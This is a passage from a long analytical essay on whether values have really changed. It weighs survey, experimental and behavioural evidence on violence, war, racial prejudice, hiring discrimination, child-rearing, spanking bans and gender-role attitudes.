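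During the later part of this rise, World Values Survey answers in western Europe were moving towards tolerance and personal choice. The homicide figures alone would suggest that Europeans were becoming more brutal, but with fewer than two killings per 100,000 people, we can infer almost nothing from them about the average person. The rise in homicide and the change in survey answers may even have had a common source, if people who cared less about respectability were readier to accept homosexuality and a few of them were readier to fight.

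Homicides in the United States rose by nearly 30% in 2020. In 2025 the number of killings fell by 18%, which brought the rate of murder and manslaughter down to 4.1 per 100,000, tied with 1955 and 1956 as the lowest since 1900, according to ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026). Younger generations replace older ones far too slowly to cause swings like these. The possible causes that experts list in the Council on Criminal Justice's *What's Driving the Drop in Homicide?* include more focused policing, more solved cases and more money for violence prevention, none of which is a change in values.

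### War

Pinker also argues that war has declined, especially since 1945. The great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War, and battle deaths fell from more than 20 per 100,000 people worldwide at the start of that war to about 0.2 in the mid-2000s. Researchers disagree about whether this is a trend or luck. A few very large wars account for most war deaths, so several quiet decades may mean only that the next very large war has not happened yet.

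Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb examined two thousand years of wars and other mass killings in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016). They found no evidence that the largest were becoming rarer, and estimated that conflicts with at least ten million deaths are more than a century apart on average. If such wars happen at random once a century on average, the chance of escaping one for 80 years is about 45%, so their absence since 1945 would not be surprising. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset reached a similar result from 95 wars between states. By his calculation, the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out clearly from chance.

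Pinker replies that the decline since 1945 appears in the number of deaths as well as the rate, and that he is describing what has happened, without promising that it will continue. *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), by Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård, gives him some support. It analyses wars of all sizes instead of focusing on the largest, and finds that wars between states probably became less deadly from around 1950. The two results are compatible, because typical wars may have become smaller while the risk of an enormous one stayed about the same.

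Neither result would settle whether values changed. Fear of nuclear weapons could keep the peace between leaders who would otherwise gladly fight, and very few people decide whether to go to war. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since 1946. About 129,000 people died in battle that year, or 1.6 per 100,000 people worldwide, roughly eight times the rate in the mid-2000s. Around four-fifths of those deaths were in Ukraine and Gaza, so decisions by a few governments and armed groups account for most of the increase.

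## Did racial prejudice decline or become harder to see?

The best-known evidence on racial prejudice in the United States is what people told pollsters. Judging by their answers, white Americans have almost entirely given up opinions that nearly all of them held in the 1950s. Some social scientists think the change is mostly genuine. Others think much of the old prejudice survives in forms that people can hold without seeming prejudiced, even to themselves.

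### Marriage between Black and white Americans

In 1958, 4% of American adults told the polling company Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. Approval rose to 20% in 1968, 48% in 1991 and 94% in 2021, the latest reading in Gallup's *Race Relations*. Gallup asked about "white and colored people" in 1958, "whites and non-whites" from 1968 to 1978, and Black and white people since then. Someone could accept a white person marrying an Asian American but not a Black American, so the middle wording may have drawn a little more approval. But approval also rose across both changes of wording, so they can't explain the trend.

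On the latent scale, going from 4% to 94% is a shift of 3.3 SD, or 1.3 SD per generation of 25 years. Even the higher of the rough estimates for British opinion on slavery was 0.8 SD per generation. But because both percentages are so close to 0% or 100%, an error of one point in each could put the shift anywhere from 3.1 to 3.5 SD.

People who hid their opinions could cause a larger error. A white person who privately approved in 1958 had good reason not to tell an interviewer, and so did someone who disapproved in 2021. If 10% really approved in 1958 and 80% in 2021, the shift would be 2.1 SD.

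Generational replacement can't account for all of the rise. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that 64% of people aged 18 to 29 and 56% of those aged 30 to 49 approved in 1991. By 2021 most of these people were 50 or over, and 91% of people that age approved. Roughly 30 points of the rise among them must have come from adults who changed their minds, or at least their answers to the survey.

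Disapproving of a marriage is different from wanting to forbid it. In January 1965, when 19 states still banned marriage between Black and white people, Gallup found that 48% of Americans approved of laws that made it a crime and 46% disapproved. Three years later, only 20% approved of such marriages. Unless approval had fallen in between, at least 18% of Americans disapproved of the marriages but also opposed the laws. People could therefore oppose the laws because they believed in personal liberty, without having changed their views on race. Supporting the laws did not always mean believing in white superiority either, since nearly three in ten Black Southerners favoured them.

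### Support for equality and support for policies

White Americans came to endorse racial equality in general terms. The share who approved of integrated schools rose from 32% in 1942 to 96% in 1995, according to Human Progress' *Declining Racist Attitudes*. The share who thought Black people should have as good a chance as white people to get any kind of job rose from 45% in 1944 to 97% in 1972.

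*Racial Attitudes in America* (1985, revised 1997), a study of survey questions by the sociologist Howard Schuman and colleagues, found much less support for government action to bring about equality than for the principle of equality. White support for federal enforcement of school integration fell during the 1970s, while support for integrated schools kept rising. A similar gap appears in more recent Gallup polls. Between 2004 and 2013, approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 72% to 84% among white adults, while the share who wanted the government to play a major role in improving the position of minorities fell from 32% to 22%.

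David Sears, a psychologist, and Donald Kinder, a political scientist, argued that open belief in Black inferiority had given way to "symbolic racism", a mixture of ill feeling towards Black people and the belief that they violate traditional values such as hard work. In a 1981 paper, they examined how white suburban voters in Los Angeles had chosen between a white mayor, Sam Yorty, and his Black challenger, Tom Bradley, in 1969 and 1973. Symbolic racism predicted votes against Bradley. Direct personal threats, such as the possibility that the city would bus a voter's children to integrated schools, made little difference.

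Kinder and Lynn Sanders later measured what they called racial resentment by asking people how far they agreed with four statements. Roughly, these are:

- other minorities worked their way up, and Black people should do the same without special favours;
- slavery and discrimination have made it hard for Black people to leave the lower class;
- Black people have got less than they deserve;
- Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder.

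The finding that white people express more resentment in counties where slavery had been common rests on questions of this kind.

Paul Sniderman and Philip Tetlock objected in 1986 that measures of symbolic racism confuse prejudice with conservatism. A person who thinks nobody should get special favours will score as racially resentful, even if they would say the same about poor white people. And if the questions already contain much of the case against affirmative action, we learn little from finding that people who score as resentful oppose it. Opposition to a policy is also weak evidence of prejudice. In a 2016 Gallup poll, 50% of Black adults said colleges should admit students solely on merit, even if few minority students got in, while 44% wanted colleges to consider race.

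Defenders of the racial resentment scale reply that it still predicts views on racial policies after controlling for general ideology. In a more direct test, Stanley Feldman and Leonie Huddy (2005) asked white people about a scholarship programme and randomly varied the race of the students it would help. Among liberals, resentment predicted opposition to scholarships for Black students but not for white ones, which looks like prejudice. Among conservatives, it predicted opposition whatever the students' race. The same score can therefore mean different things in different people, so average resentment is a poor guide to how common prejudice is.

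Racial resentment scores are an uncertain measure of how prejudice has changed. White Americans' average score moved little between the late 1980s and about 2012, which fits the idea that prejudice had survived in a new form. It then fell sharply among Democrats and much less among Republicans, so party loyalty probably affects the answers too.

### Answers that nobody can trace

In 1997, James Kuklinski, Michael Cobb and Martin Gilens reported a list experiment from a 1991 survey of white Americans. Interviewers read respondents a list of things that might make people angry, such as a higher tax on petrol, and asked how many made them angry, but not which ones. For a randomly chosen group of respondents, the list also included a Black family moving in next door. In the South, adding that item raised the average count by about 0.42, which implies that about 42% of white Southerners were angry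 at the idea. The figure was far lower outside the South.

If each version of the list goes to 150 people and the counts have an SD of 0.9, such an estimate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Even so, the result suggests that many white Southerners held views they would not admit to an interviewer. It can't show whether those views had become rarer, because nobody used the same list in the 1950s.

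Referendum votes are secret, so they offer another check on whether people tell pollsters the truth. In November 2000, Alabama voted by about 60% to 40% to remove a ban on interracial marriage from its constitution, where it had been unenforceable since 1967. Two years later, 59% of Southerners told Gallup they approved of marriages between Black and white people. Alabama isn't the whole South, and some people who disapproved of the marriages would still have voted to remove the ban. But the two results are close, which gives no sign that large numbers of people were lying to Gallup.

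### What employers do

Researchers can observe discrimination in hiring without asking anyone's opinion. They send employers invented applications that are equally strong on average but carry names typical of different racial groups. Then they count the callbacks, meaning invitations to interview or requests for more information, and calculate

discrimination ratio = (white callbacks ÷ white applications) ÷ (minority callbacks ÷ minority applications)

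With a ratio of 1.5, a minority applicant has to send three applications to get as many callbacks as a white applicant gets from two.

*Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows No Change in Racial Discrimination in Hiring* (Quillian, Pager and colleagues, 2017) combined 24 American experiments conducted since 1989. White applicants received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants on average, and this advantage did not shrink over 25 years. Approval of interracial marriage almost doubled in the same period.

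*Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities* (Quillian and Lee, 2022) examined 90 experiments in six Western countries and found almost no change in discrimination on average. Discrimination fell in France from a very high level, and there was some evidence that it rose in the Netherlands. Applicants of Middle Eastern or North African origin faced more discrimination after 2000 than in the 1990s.

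The American experiments in that analysis go back only to 1985, so they don't cover the years just after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in hiring. Quillian and Lee cite evidence that American employers did discriminate less in the 1960s and early 1970s. White support for equal job chances had also nearly finished rising by 1972. So the flat results since 1989 are not evidence that the earlier change in attitudes was insincere.

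Hiring experiments suggest that the racial gap in callbacks has narrowed, but the size of the improvement depends on how the gap is measured. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent over 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They found that a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9%. In an experiment in Boston and Chicago twenty years earlier, white names received 50% more callbacks, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). But those employers contacted only about 8% of applicants, compared with 24% in the newer experiment, so the 50% advantage was a gap of only about 3 percentage points. The drop from about 3 points to 2.1 is a smaller improvement than the ratios suggest.

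The higher contact rate can't fully explain the small gap, though. *Do black lives matter to employers?* found that 24.5% of white applicants and 17.9% of Black applicants in Boston and Philadelphia got a response before a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020. That is a ratio of 1.37 at a similar contact rate. Very large companies may discriminate less than others, as Kline and colleagues suggest. Even among these companies, the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

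Discrimination also depends on the job. Nunley, Seals and Wang (2026) sent 36,880 applications for jobs aimed at new graduates, and callbacks for management jobs were at least 28% lower for Black men. They attribute this to employers discriminating more where hiring depends on subjective judgement instead of qualifications they can verify.

Discrimination can persist even after a large change in public opinion. White applicants would get 1.36 times as many callbacks as equally good Black applicants if about a quarter of the employers who would call a white applicant ignored the Black one, and the rest treated both alike. Some of that quarter might approve of interracial marriage but still assume that applicants with certain names will be less capable, or that customers prefer white staff. Kline and colleagues found larger gaps in industries where many jobs involve dealing with people, which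 fits the assumption about customers.

### Whom people marry

Intermarriage has increased, though far less than approval of it. According to the Pew Research Center, 18% of Black newlyweds in 2015 had married someone of another race or ethnicity, up from 5% in 1980. Census estimates cited by Gallup put marriages between Black and white people at under 1% of all American marriages in the 2000s, about double the share in the early 1980s. A low rate doesn't prove that people are unwilling to intermarry, because couples often meet through neighbourhoods, schools and churches, many of which are still largely segregated.

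Approving of a stranger's marriage is easy, so a question about one's own family is a harder test. The GSS asks people how they would feel if a close relative married a Black person. Pew found that the share of non-Black adults who would oppose it fell from 63% in 1990 to 14% in 2016. This is a latent-scale shift of 1.4 SD in 26 years, slightly faster than the fall in disapproval in Gallup's polls over about the same period. The growth in tolerance apparently extended to marriages in people's own families.

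### The implicit test

The Implicit Association Test tries to measure attitudes without asking about them. A computer shows faces and words one at a time, and the person sorts them with two keys. In one round, white faces and pleasant words share one key while Black faces and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, the pairings are swapped. The score is

D = (average time with Black and pleasant paired − average time with white and pleasant paired) ÷ SD of the response times

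A positive score means the person responded faster when white faces and pleasant words shared a key. People have less opportunity to control their answers on this test than in an ordinary survey, according to the University of Illinois' *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (2025).

Charlesworth and Banaji (2022) reported that implicit race bias among American visitors to Project Implicit, a website that offers the test, fell by 26% between 2007 and 2020, while implicit bias against gay people fell by nearly two-thirds. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) extended the analysis to 2024, with about 9.5 million respondents across seven topics. In the table, positive numbers mean a preference for white or straight people, and stated preferences are on a scale from −3 to 3.

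| | 2007 | Start of 2021 | End of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race, implicit | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Race, stated | 0.31 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sexuality, implicit | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Sexuality, stated | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Forecasts from the earlier data had predicted that bias on both subjects would keep falling. Charlesworth had expected implicit anti-gay bias to reach zero between 2025 and 2045. Instead, bias rose slightly on all seven subjects after 2020. Some of these changes look dramatic as percentages in the 2026 paper. For example, stated race bias rose by 79%, but that was 0.03 points on a seven-point scale.

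Race bias rose similarly among liberals and conservatives. On sexuality, conservatives' implicit score rose from 0.33 to 0.39, while liberals stayed at −0.04, a slight preference for gay people. Young people, who had previously moved fastest towards neutrality, now moved fastest away from it. Their implicit score rose from 0.23 to 0.26 on race and from 0.02 to 0.07 on sexuality. Polls don't show young men turning against gay rights in the same way. Survey Center on American Life (2026) reports that Generation Z men (born from the late 1990s) are no more conservative on gay rights than older millennials.

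The difference may come from who takes the test. Project Implicit's respondents are volunteers, and about two-thirds of them are women. Charlesworth and colleagues weighted each month's results to keep the mix of age, sex, race, education and politics constant, but weighting can't correct for other differences between people who visit the site and people who don't.

Critics also point out that the same person can get quite different scores on different days, and that the scores predict individual behaviour only weakly. This matters less for trends, because random errors largely cancel out in averages of millions of people. A more serious problem is that people may associate Black faces with unpleasant words because of what they see in news and films, even if they reject the association. The fall in scores might then reflect a change in news and films more than a change in values. Patrick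 Forscher and colleagues (2019) reviewed nearly 500 studies that tried to shift implicit scores, and found little evidence that shifting the scores changed behaviour.

### How much of the change do other measures confirm?

The measures can be compared from 2007, when the implicit series begins, to 2021.

| Measure | 2007 | 2021 | Shift towards equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of marriage between Black and white people | 77% | 94% | 0.8 SD |
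| Stated preference for white people | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.3 SD |
| Implicit preference for white people | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.2 SD |

Implicit scores shifted a little over a quarter as far as approval of interracial marriage. Much of that difference arises because the two measures used different questions and samples. Among Project Implicit's volunteers, implicit scores moved about two-thirds as far as stated preferences, measured in standard deviations, even though the volunteers had much less control over their implicit scores. This suggests that politeness explains only a minority of the change in what they said about race, if the test measures attitudes at all.

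The rise in intermarriage, the Alabama vote and the reduction in job discrimination after 1964 are the evidence of a real change in the decades before 2007. They cannot show whether private opinion moved by 3.3 SD or by 2, but even 2 SD would be among the largest changes on record. The evidence does not confirm equal treatment by employers. Since 1989, white Americans have become much more willing to accept a Black son-in-law or daughter-in-law, but Black applicants' chances of a callback relative to equally qualified white applicants have improved little if at all.

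## How far have obedience and the physical punishment of children lost approval?

Polls on child-rearing measure values more directly than polls on race, because they record what people want children to become rather than how people feel about strangers, neighbours and in-laws. The American evidence begins with a 1924 survey of mothers in one Indiana town, before national opinion polling existed.

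### Middletown in 1924 and 1978

In their study of Muncie, Indiana, which they called Middletown, the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd gave 141 mothers a list of fifteen qualities, including frankness, curiosity and patriotism, and asked which three they considered most important in training children. In 1978, another team gave the same list to 333 married women in the town. Alwin (1988) compared the answers in *Historical Changes in Parental Orientations to Children*.

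| Among the three most important | 1924 | 1978 | Latent-scale shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict obedience | 45% | 17% | −0.8 SD |
| Loyalty to the church | 50% | 22% | −0.8 SD |
| Good manners | 31% | 23% | −0.2 SD |
| Independence | 25% | 76% | +1.4 SD |

The samples were small, but sampling error can't explain changes this large. Factory workers' wives also fell from about three-quarters of the sample in 1924 to well under half in 1978, but independence rose in both classes, from 17% to 67% in the working class and from 46% to 84% in what the Lynds called the business class. If the 1978 sample had had the class mix of 1924, independence would still have reached 71%.

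The women also said how they thought their own mothers would have answered about thirty years earlier. Of those interviewed in 1924, 64% put strict obedience among their mothers' top three. Of those interviewed in 1978, 44% did, almost the same as the share of the 1924 women who had chosen it for themselves. Adults may misremember how strict their parents were, but if these memories are accurate, obedience became less important to mothers before 1924, held steady until the 1940s and then fell quickly.

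The Muncie surveys also covered partly different families. *Social Change in Middletown* estimates that only about a third of the high school students surveyed in 1977 had grandparents among the students of 1924. The word "strict" may have come to sound harsher, too. In national surveys from 1973 to 1975, 30% of adults ranked "obeys his parents well" among their top three of thirteen qualities, nearly twice the share of Muncie women who chose "strict obedience" a few years later.

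### From obedience to hard work

Surveys in Detroit asked people to rank five things a child might learn to prepare for life: to obey, to be popular, to think for himself, to work hard and to help others. Between 1958 and 1983, obedience fell from second place to fourth. Thinking for oneself was already first, and its lead grew.

The first national comparison suggested that fathers had come to value obedience less. In 1964, the sociologist Melvin Kohn asked fathers to choose the most desirable quality for one of their own children, and 23.5% chose obedience. In 1973, when the GSS asked a similar question, only 13.4% of fathers did. Kohn objected that the later survey asked about children in general and included fathers of older children, who tend to care more about maturity than obedience. Alwin (1989), in *Changes in Qualities Valued in Children in the United States*, reanalysed the data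 to address this objection and still found a real shift from obedience towards autonomy. The evidence for further change after the early 1970s was weaker.

The share of adults who put obedience in their top three recovered slightly, from 30% in 1973–75 to 33% in 1983–84. Among those who were 16 to 24 at the first date, it rose from 22% to 32% by the time they were 25 to 34. Many of them had become parents in between, and raising young children may have led them to value obedience more.

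The GSS adopted the Detroit list in 1986. Demo Memo (2021), a blog on population statistics, gives the shares who ranked each quality first.

| Most important for a child to learn | 1986 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To think for oneself | 51% | 42% |
| To work hard | 11% | 28% |
| To help others | 14% | 21% |
| To obey | 23% | 10% |

Parents' support for obedience continued to decline, but so did their support for autonomy. Parents with little money or schooling became less likely to put obedience first, while richer and better-educated parents became less likely to choose thinking for oneself. The phrase "from obedience to autonomy" describes the mid-twentieth century well but not the decades since.

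### Approving of spanking and doing it

In 1968, 94% of American adults said they could imagine a situation in which they would approve of a parent spanking a healthy child over a year old. Since 1986, the General Social Survey has asked a question that is harder to agree with, whether it is sometimes necessary to discipline a child with "a good, hard spanking". In 1986, 83% agreed. Approval had fallen to 68% by 1994, though some of the fall since 1968 must come from the change of question.

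Some of the decline in approval of physical punishment came from adults changing their minds. Approval fell by similar amounts in every age group between 1968 and 1994, and people aged 44 or over in 1994 were already adults in 1968, when nearly everybody approved.

Approval then stopped falling. It stayed between 68% and 72% in the decade to 2014, according to the Press Herald, and was still 66% in 2018. *As views on spanking shift worldwide, most US adults support it*, by the social work professor Erickson, gives a more recent figure of 56%. That figure almost certainly comes from a survey after 2018, so the GSS's new interview methods may account for part of the 10-point drop. In the American Family Survey, which gets less agreement because it offers a neutral answer, approval fell from 54% in 2015 to 47% in 2021, according to Deseret News' *Which Americans support spanking kids?* (2021).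 Approval has probably started to fall again, though perhaps by less than ten points.

Spanking became less common during a period when approval of it hardly changed. The share of parents with children aged 2 to 12 who said they spanked them fell from 50% in 1993 to 35% in 2017, according to MinnPost's *Millennials and Gen Xers are less likely to spank their children* (2020). *Corporal punishment* (2022) cites other studies in which the spanking of kindergarten-age children fell by 26% to 40% between 1988 and 2011.

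Parents may have become less willing to admit to spanking, which would exaggerate the decline. But approval and reported spanking can also differ when parents answer truthfully. A mother can believe that a hard spanking is sometimes necessary and never face a situation that she thinks requires one. The approval question also goes to all adults, including those whose children left home decades ago. Someone who looked only at the GSS question would have missed most of a large change in how Americans treat their children.

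American schools have been slower to give up physical punishment. NPR's *15 states have laws that allow corporal punishment in schools* (2026) describes an Arkansas mother whose son was in kindergarten when his school let her choose between a three-day suspension and a paddling by an administrator.

### Did Sweden's ban change opinion?

In 1979, Sweden became the first country to forbid parents to hit their children. One of the law's aims was to change public attitudes, according to Durrant's *Evaluating the Success of Sweden's Corporal Punishment Ban* (1999). *The Effect of Banning Corporal Punishment in Europe* (2013) reports that the government publicised the ban heavily and that more than 90% of Swedes knew about it within a year. It also cites several researchers who credit the ban with changing Swedish parents' attitudes and behaviour.

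Swedish opinion had turned against corporal punishment well before the 1979 ban. The share of Swedes who said it was sometimes necessary fell from 53% in 1965 to 42% in 1968 and 35% in 1971. *Changing public attitudes towards corporal punishment*, which reviewed the Swedish polls, concluded that the 1979 law did not reduce public support. The later figures are consistent with this. Yes Vote's *Report on Sweden's corporal punishment ban after 30 years* (2010), a campaign site's summary of a government report, says about 9% of parents still believed in corporal punishment. Support fell by three points a year before 1971 and by less than one point a year afterwards. Some slowing is inevitable as support nears zero, but the shift on the latent scale also slowed, from about 0.08 SD a year to under 0.03.

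Defenders of legal reform can reasonably reply that the 1979 ban was only the last step. In 1957 parliament removed the criminal-law excuse for parents who hurt a child while punishing it, and in 1966 it deleted parents' right to punish physically from family law. The fast fall in support came just after that second change. Support might also have levelled off without the ban, as it did for about twenty years in the United States. Sweden alone can't settle this, and other countries add little evidence. Even *The positive impact of prohibition of corporal punishment on children* (2023), a review that favours bans, reports that only a few countries have comparable surveys from before and after a ban.

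My reading of the order of events would be too strong if it denied the law any role, 

because smacking itself became much rarer. Over half of Swedish children were smacked at least once a year in the 1960s, and only around 10% by 2000. What the polls rule out is a law imposed on a hostile public, as Britain's abolition of hanging was.

Erickson counts 68 countries that have banned all hitting of children, including by parents. Yet WHO's *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026) estimates that 1.2 billion children, about half the world's children, are still physically punished at home each year.

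### Where people still prize obedience

WVS respondents pick, from a list of eleven qualities, up to five that they consider especially important for children to learn at home. The Policy Institute at King's College London's *Good manners, obedience and unselfishness* compared the answers in 24 countries. The share who picked obedience was highest in Nigeria (58%), Mexico (57%) and Egypt (56%), and lowest in Japan (3%).

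In Britain, the share of people who chose obedience fell from 50% in 1998 to 11% in 2022, a latent-scale shift of 1.2 SD in a single generation. Starting from 1998 slightly exaggerates the trend because support peaked that year. In 1990 obedience ranked just above independence, which 43% of people chose, so at least 43% must have chosen obedience. The British still value discipline in other forms. The share choosing hard work rose from 29% to 48% between 1990 and 2022, and 85% of people in the UK still choose good manners.

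Pakistan went the other way. The share who chose obedience there rose from 32% in the first survey to 49% in the latest.

People can value obedience in children without approving of beating them. Only 18 of the countries had comparable data on whether parents are ever justified in beating children, and in most of them fewer than one person in ten said yes. Nigeria had the highest share at 38%, well below the share of Nigerians who want children to be obedient.

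### Authority outside the family

The political scientist Neil Nevitte argued in *The Decline of Deference* (1996) that people were becoming less deferential at home, at work and in politics at the same time. He compared WVS answers from 1981 and 1990 in Canada, the United States and western Europe, and suggested that people who learn to expect a say in the family also come to expect one from employers and governments. The Muncie results fit this fairly well, since loyalty to the church fell there by about as much as strict obedience did. But nine years is a short time, and a link between attitudes to authority in the family and elsewhere doesn't show that attitudes in the family changed first.

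Alwin analysed a 1985 survey that asked people in four countries how important it was for schools to teach respect for authority. Older people rated it as more important than younger people did.

| Average importance of respect for authority | Aged 18–24 | Aged 65–74 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| West Germany | 1.75 | 2.41 |
| Italy | 2.32 | 3.24 |
| Great Britain | 2.76 | 3.45 |
| United States | 3.23 | 3.45 |

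The difference between age groups could be a generational decline or an effect of ageing. The differences between countries are at least as striking. The oldest Germans cared less about respect for authority than the youngest Americans did, perhaps because the word "authority" had unhappy associations in Germany after Nazi rule.

In the same survey, young Americans rated teaching children to make their own judgements at 3.37, barely above respect for authority. When people can rate each quality separately, they often want both. In rankings like those in Muncie and Detroit, they have to choose, so a fall in obedience on those lists means that parents now value something else more, but they may still expect children to do as they are told.

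### Why did obedience lose ground?

More schooling has the most direct support as an explanation. Educated parents put less weight on obedience, and Alwin found that rising education explained some of the American change between 1964 and 1984. Education can't explain all of it, because in Detroit support for obedience also fell among people with the same level of education. It also doesn't explain why support for thinking for oneself fell after 1986, while Americans kept getting more schooling.

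Kohn's own explanation, as *The intergenerational reproduction of self-direction at work* summarises it, was that parents whose jobs are complex, varied and loosely supervised come to value self-direction in their children, while parents who have to follow orders value conformity. This explains the differences between classes better than it explains the trend, because the value placed on obedience fell within both broad occupational classes, unless the jobs within each class had also become freer.

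Religion also matters. Alwin found that churchgoers valued obedience more even at the same level of education, and that the change was greatest among Catholics, whose church had become more accepting of individual judgement after the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s. Religion News Service reports that many members of evangelical and historically Black Protestant churches still rank obedience highly. But falling attendance can directly explain only a little of the change. In the American Family Survey, weekly worshippers were about 20 percentage points more likely to say that spanking may be needed than people who seldom or never attend. If weekly attendance fell by 20 points and nothing else changed, approval would fall by only about 4 points.

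Smaller families are a plausible cause, because a parent of two has more time to negotiate than a parent of six, but the timing does not fit well. Support for obedience was already falling in Detroit between 1958 and 1971, just after the peak of the baby boom, and it fell sharply in Britain after 1998, when family size was changing little. Mexicans now have about two children each, yet they value obedience almost as much as Nigerians, who have far more children.

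One change in the British survey is harder to explain in any of these ways. Among people born before the end of the Second World War, the share who considered obedience especially important fell from 56% in 1999 to 24% in 2022. They had finished school and raised their children long before, and most were retired or close to it. Deaths can't explain the fall either, unless those who prized obedience were only a quarter as likely as the others to survive. The shift is about 0.4 SD per decade, about five times the typical change among adults in long-running panels. These people apparently changed their minds in old age, perhaps after watching their children raise the grandchildren.

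## How far have views of women's roles and of homosexuality moved?

While parents came to care less about obedience, people's views of women's roles and of homosexuality also changed. In the United States, views of women's roles shifted over most of a century, with a stall in the 1990s. Views of homosexuality hardly moved until about 1990 and then changed within a generation.

### Women in work and politics

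In 1936, Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money if she had a husband capable of supporting her. Only 18% did. Millions were out of work, and many people thought such a wife was taking a job from a man with a family to feed, so some may have objected to second incomes more than to working wives. By 1969, in a much better economy, 55% approved.

In 1937, 33% said they would vote for a woman for president if she were "qualified in every other respect", wording that implies being a woman is a missing qualification. By 1949 Gallup was asking about a well-qualified nominee "who happened to be a woman", and 48% said yes. Some of that 15-point rise may come from the friendlier wording. Support passed 50% in 1955 and 90% in 1999, and was 93% in 2020. Gallup's *Felonies, Old Age Heavily Count Against Candidates* reports that it was still above 90% in January 2024,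 with little difference between the parties.

The share of people who would accept a woman as president rose from 33% to 93%, a latent-scale shift of 1.9 SD, or about 0.6 SD per 25-year generation. Opinion in the 1930s depended heavily on the role. In the year of the 33% figure, 66% wanted to let women serve on juries.

People may overstate their willingness to vote for a woman. In an American University poll taken about a year after Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election, nearly one in five voters said that they or someone close to them would not back a woman for president, Firstpost reports. Because the question also covers friends and family, this figure can be about three times the refusal rate in Gallup's polls even if everyone answers truthfully. If 6% of people would refuse, and everyone answers for themselves and two random others, 17% would report a refusal.

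For opinion on family life, the best American series is a set of four statements in the GSS, which date from 1977. Roughly, these are:

- mothers with jobs can be just as close to their children as mothers without them;
- everyone is better off when men pursue careers and women run the household;
- having a mother with a job tends to harm children under school age;
- men generally have a better temperament for politics than women.

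Union College's *Stalled gender revolution progressing again* reports that about two-thirds of Americans gave traditional answers to four questions about women's roles in 1977, and about two-thirds gave egalitarian ones by 1994. That is a shift of nearly 0.9 SD in 17 years, about twice the average pace of change in views on a woman president. The answers then stopped becoming more egalitarian and drifted back slightly until 2006. They have since become more egalitarian again, though more slowly than in the 1980s. The sociologist David Cotter found that by 2016, answers to all four questions were more egalitarian than at their mid-1990s peak.

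### Why did the trend stall?

Slower generational replacement is part of the answer. In 1977, the gap between baby boomers and the generation born before 1928 was nearly as large as the whole population's movement over the next four decades. The gaps between boomers, Generation X and millennials are far smaller, so the average now changes less as older people die and younger people turn eighteen. This could have slowed the trend, but it can't explain why attitudes turned back within every generation at about the same time.

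Cotter, Hermsen and Vanneman (2011), in *The End of the Gender Revolution?*, documented the stall and first looked for its cause in jobs, politics, family patterns and religion. Most changes in these areas came at the wrong time or went in the wrong direction to explain it. A conservative backlash, for example, should have shown up in the 1980s, under President Reagan. They proposed a cultural cause in *Reframing Gender Equality* (2011), an essay for the sociology blog Work in Progress. They call it "egalitarian essentialism", the belief that women and men deserve equal opportunities but are naturally good at different things. Someone who holds this belief can see staying at home with children as a woman's free choice, and so as compatible with equality. They point out that attitudes turned back most among parents and in households with working women, where the strain between job and family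 was greatest.

In a comment on the essay, the sociologist Don Tomaskovic-Devey objected that essentialism is old and that political pressure had changed instead. His evidence comes from workplaces, where Black women's progress into jobs alongside white men levelled off around 1980, when the civil rights movement had lost its force, while white women's continued into the 1990s. His account explains hiring reasonably well but is weaker on attitudes, because egalitarian views began to rise again after 2006 without any obvious return of the pressure.

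A third explanation is long working hours. The share of American men working at least 50 hours a week rose from 21% in 1979 to 27% in 2000. When a man works that much, someone else usually has to run the home, and couples may come to see this as natural. Shu and Meagher (2018), in *Beyond the Stalled Gender Revolution*, tested this explanation and two others on about 45,000 GSS interviews from 20 survey years. One of the others is that attitudes follow women's progress in employment and pay. The other is that attitudes become more traditional in prosperous times, when families can afford to live on one income.

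Changes in people's education, families, jobs and beliefs explained about 32% of the differences between survey years. Adding women's progress in employment and pay brought this to 75%, and adding men's long hours brought it to 92%. Economic growth made no significant difference. Women's progress fits the early rise in egalitarian attitudes but not the stall, because it continued until about 2000, several years after attitudes had turned. Men's long hours fit the stall better, because they rose during it and eased as it ended.

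The 92% is less decisive than it sounds. Differences between survey years made up only about 4% of the total variation in attitudes, and Shu and Meagher had just 20 years to fit. Anything else that rose in the late 1990s and fell in the 2000s would have done well in the same test. Long hours are a plausible cause, but a similar trend isn't enough to establish that, and the researchers who proposed egalitarian essentialism admitted that nobody had yet found a convincing way to test the rival accounts.

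### Who should get a scarce job?

People answering the World Values Survey question on whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce must choose between equality and a man's role as provider. In five Western European countries, agreement that men have more right fell from 34% to 20% between 1990 and 2006. Worldwide results are harder to read because the countries surveyed changed between waves. VoxDash's *Unemployment*, which pools all the countries in a wave, puts agreement at 38% in the late 1990s, and VoxDash gives 37% for the mid-2010s.

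*Traditional attitudes toward gender roles are increasing among young people* (Menkhoff and Wrohlich, 2025) combines this item with two others, on university education and political leadership, in an index from 0 to 1. The average across countries rose from 0.53 around 1995 to 0.62 around 2020, and the result was similar for the 62 countries with surveys at both dates. Differences between countries also grew, and in over a third of countries the youngest adults are more traditional than slightly older adults.

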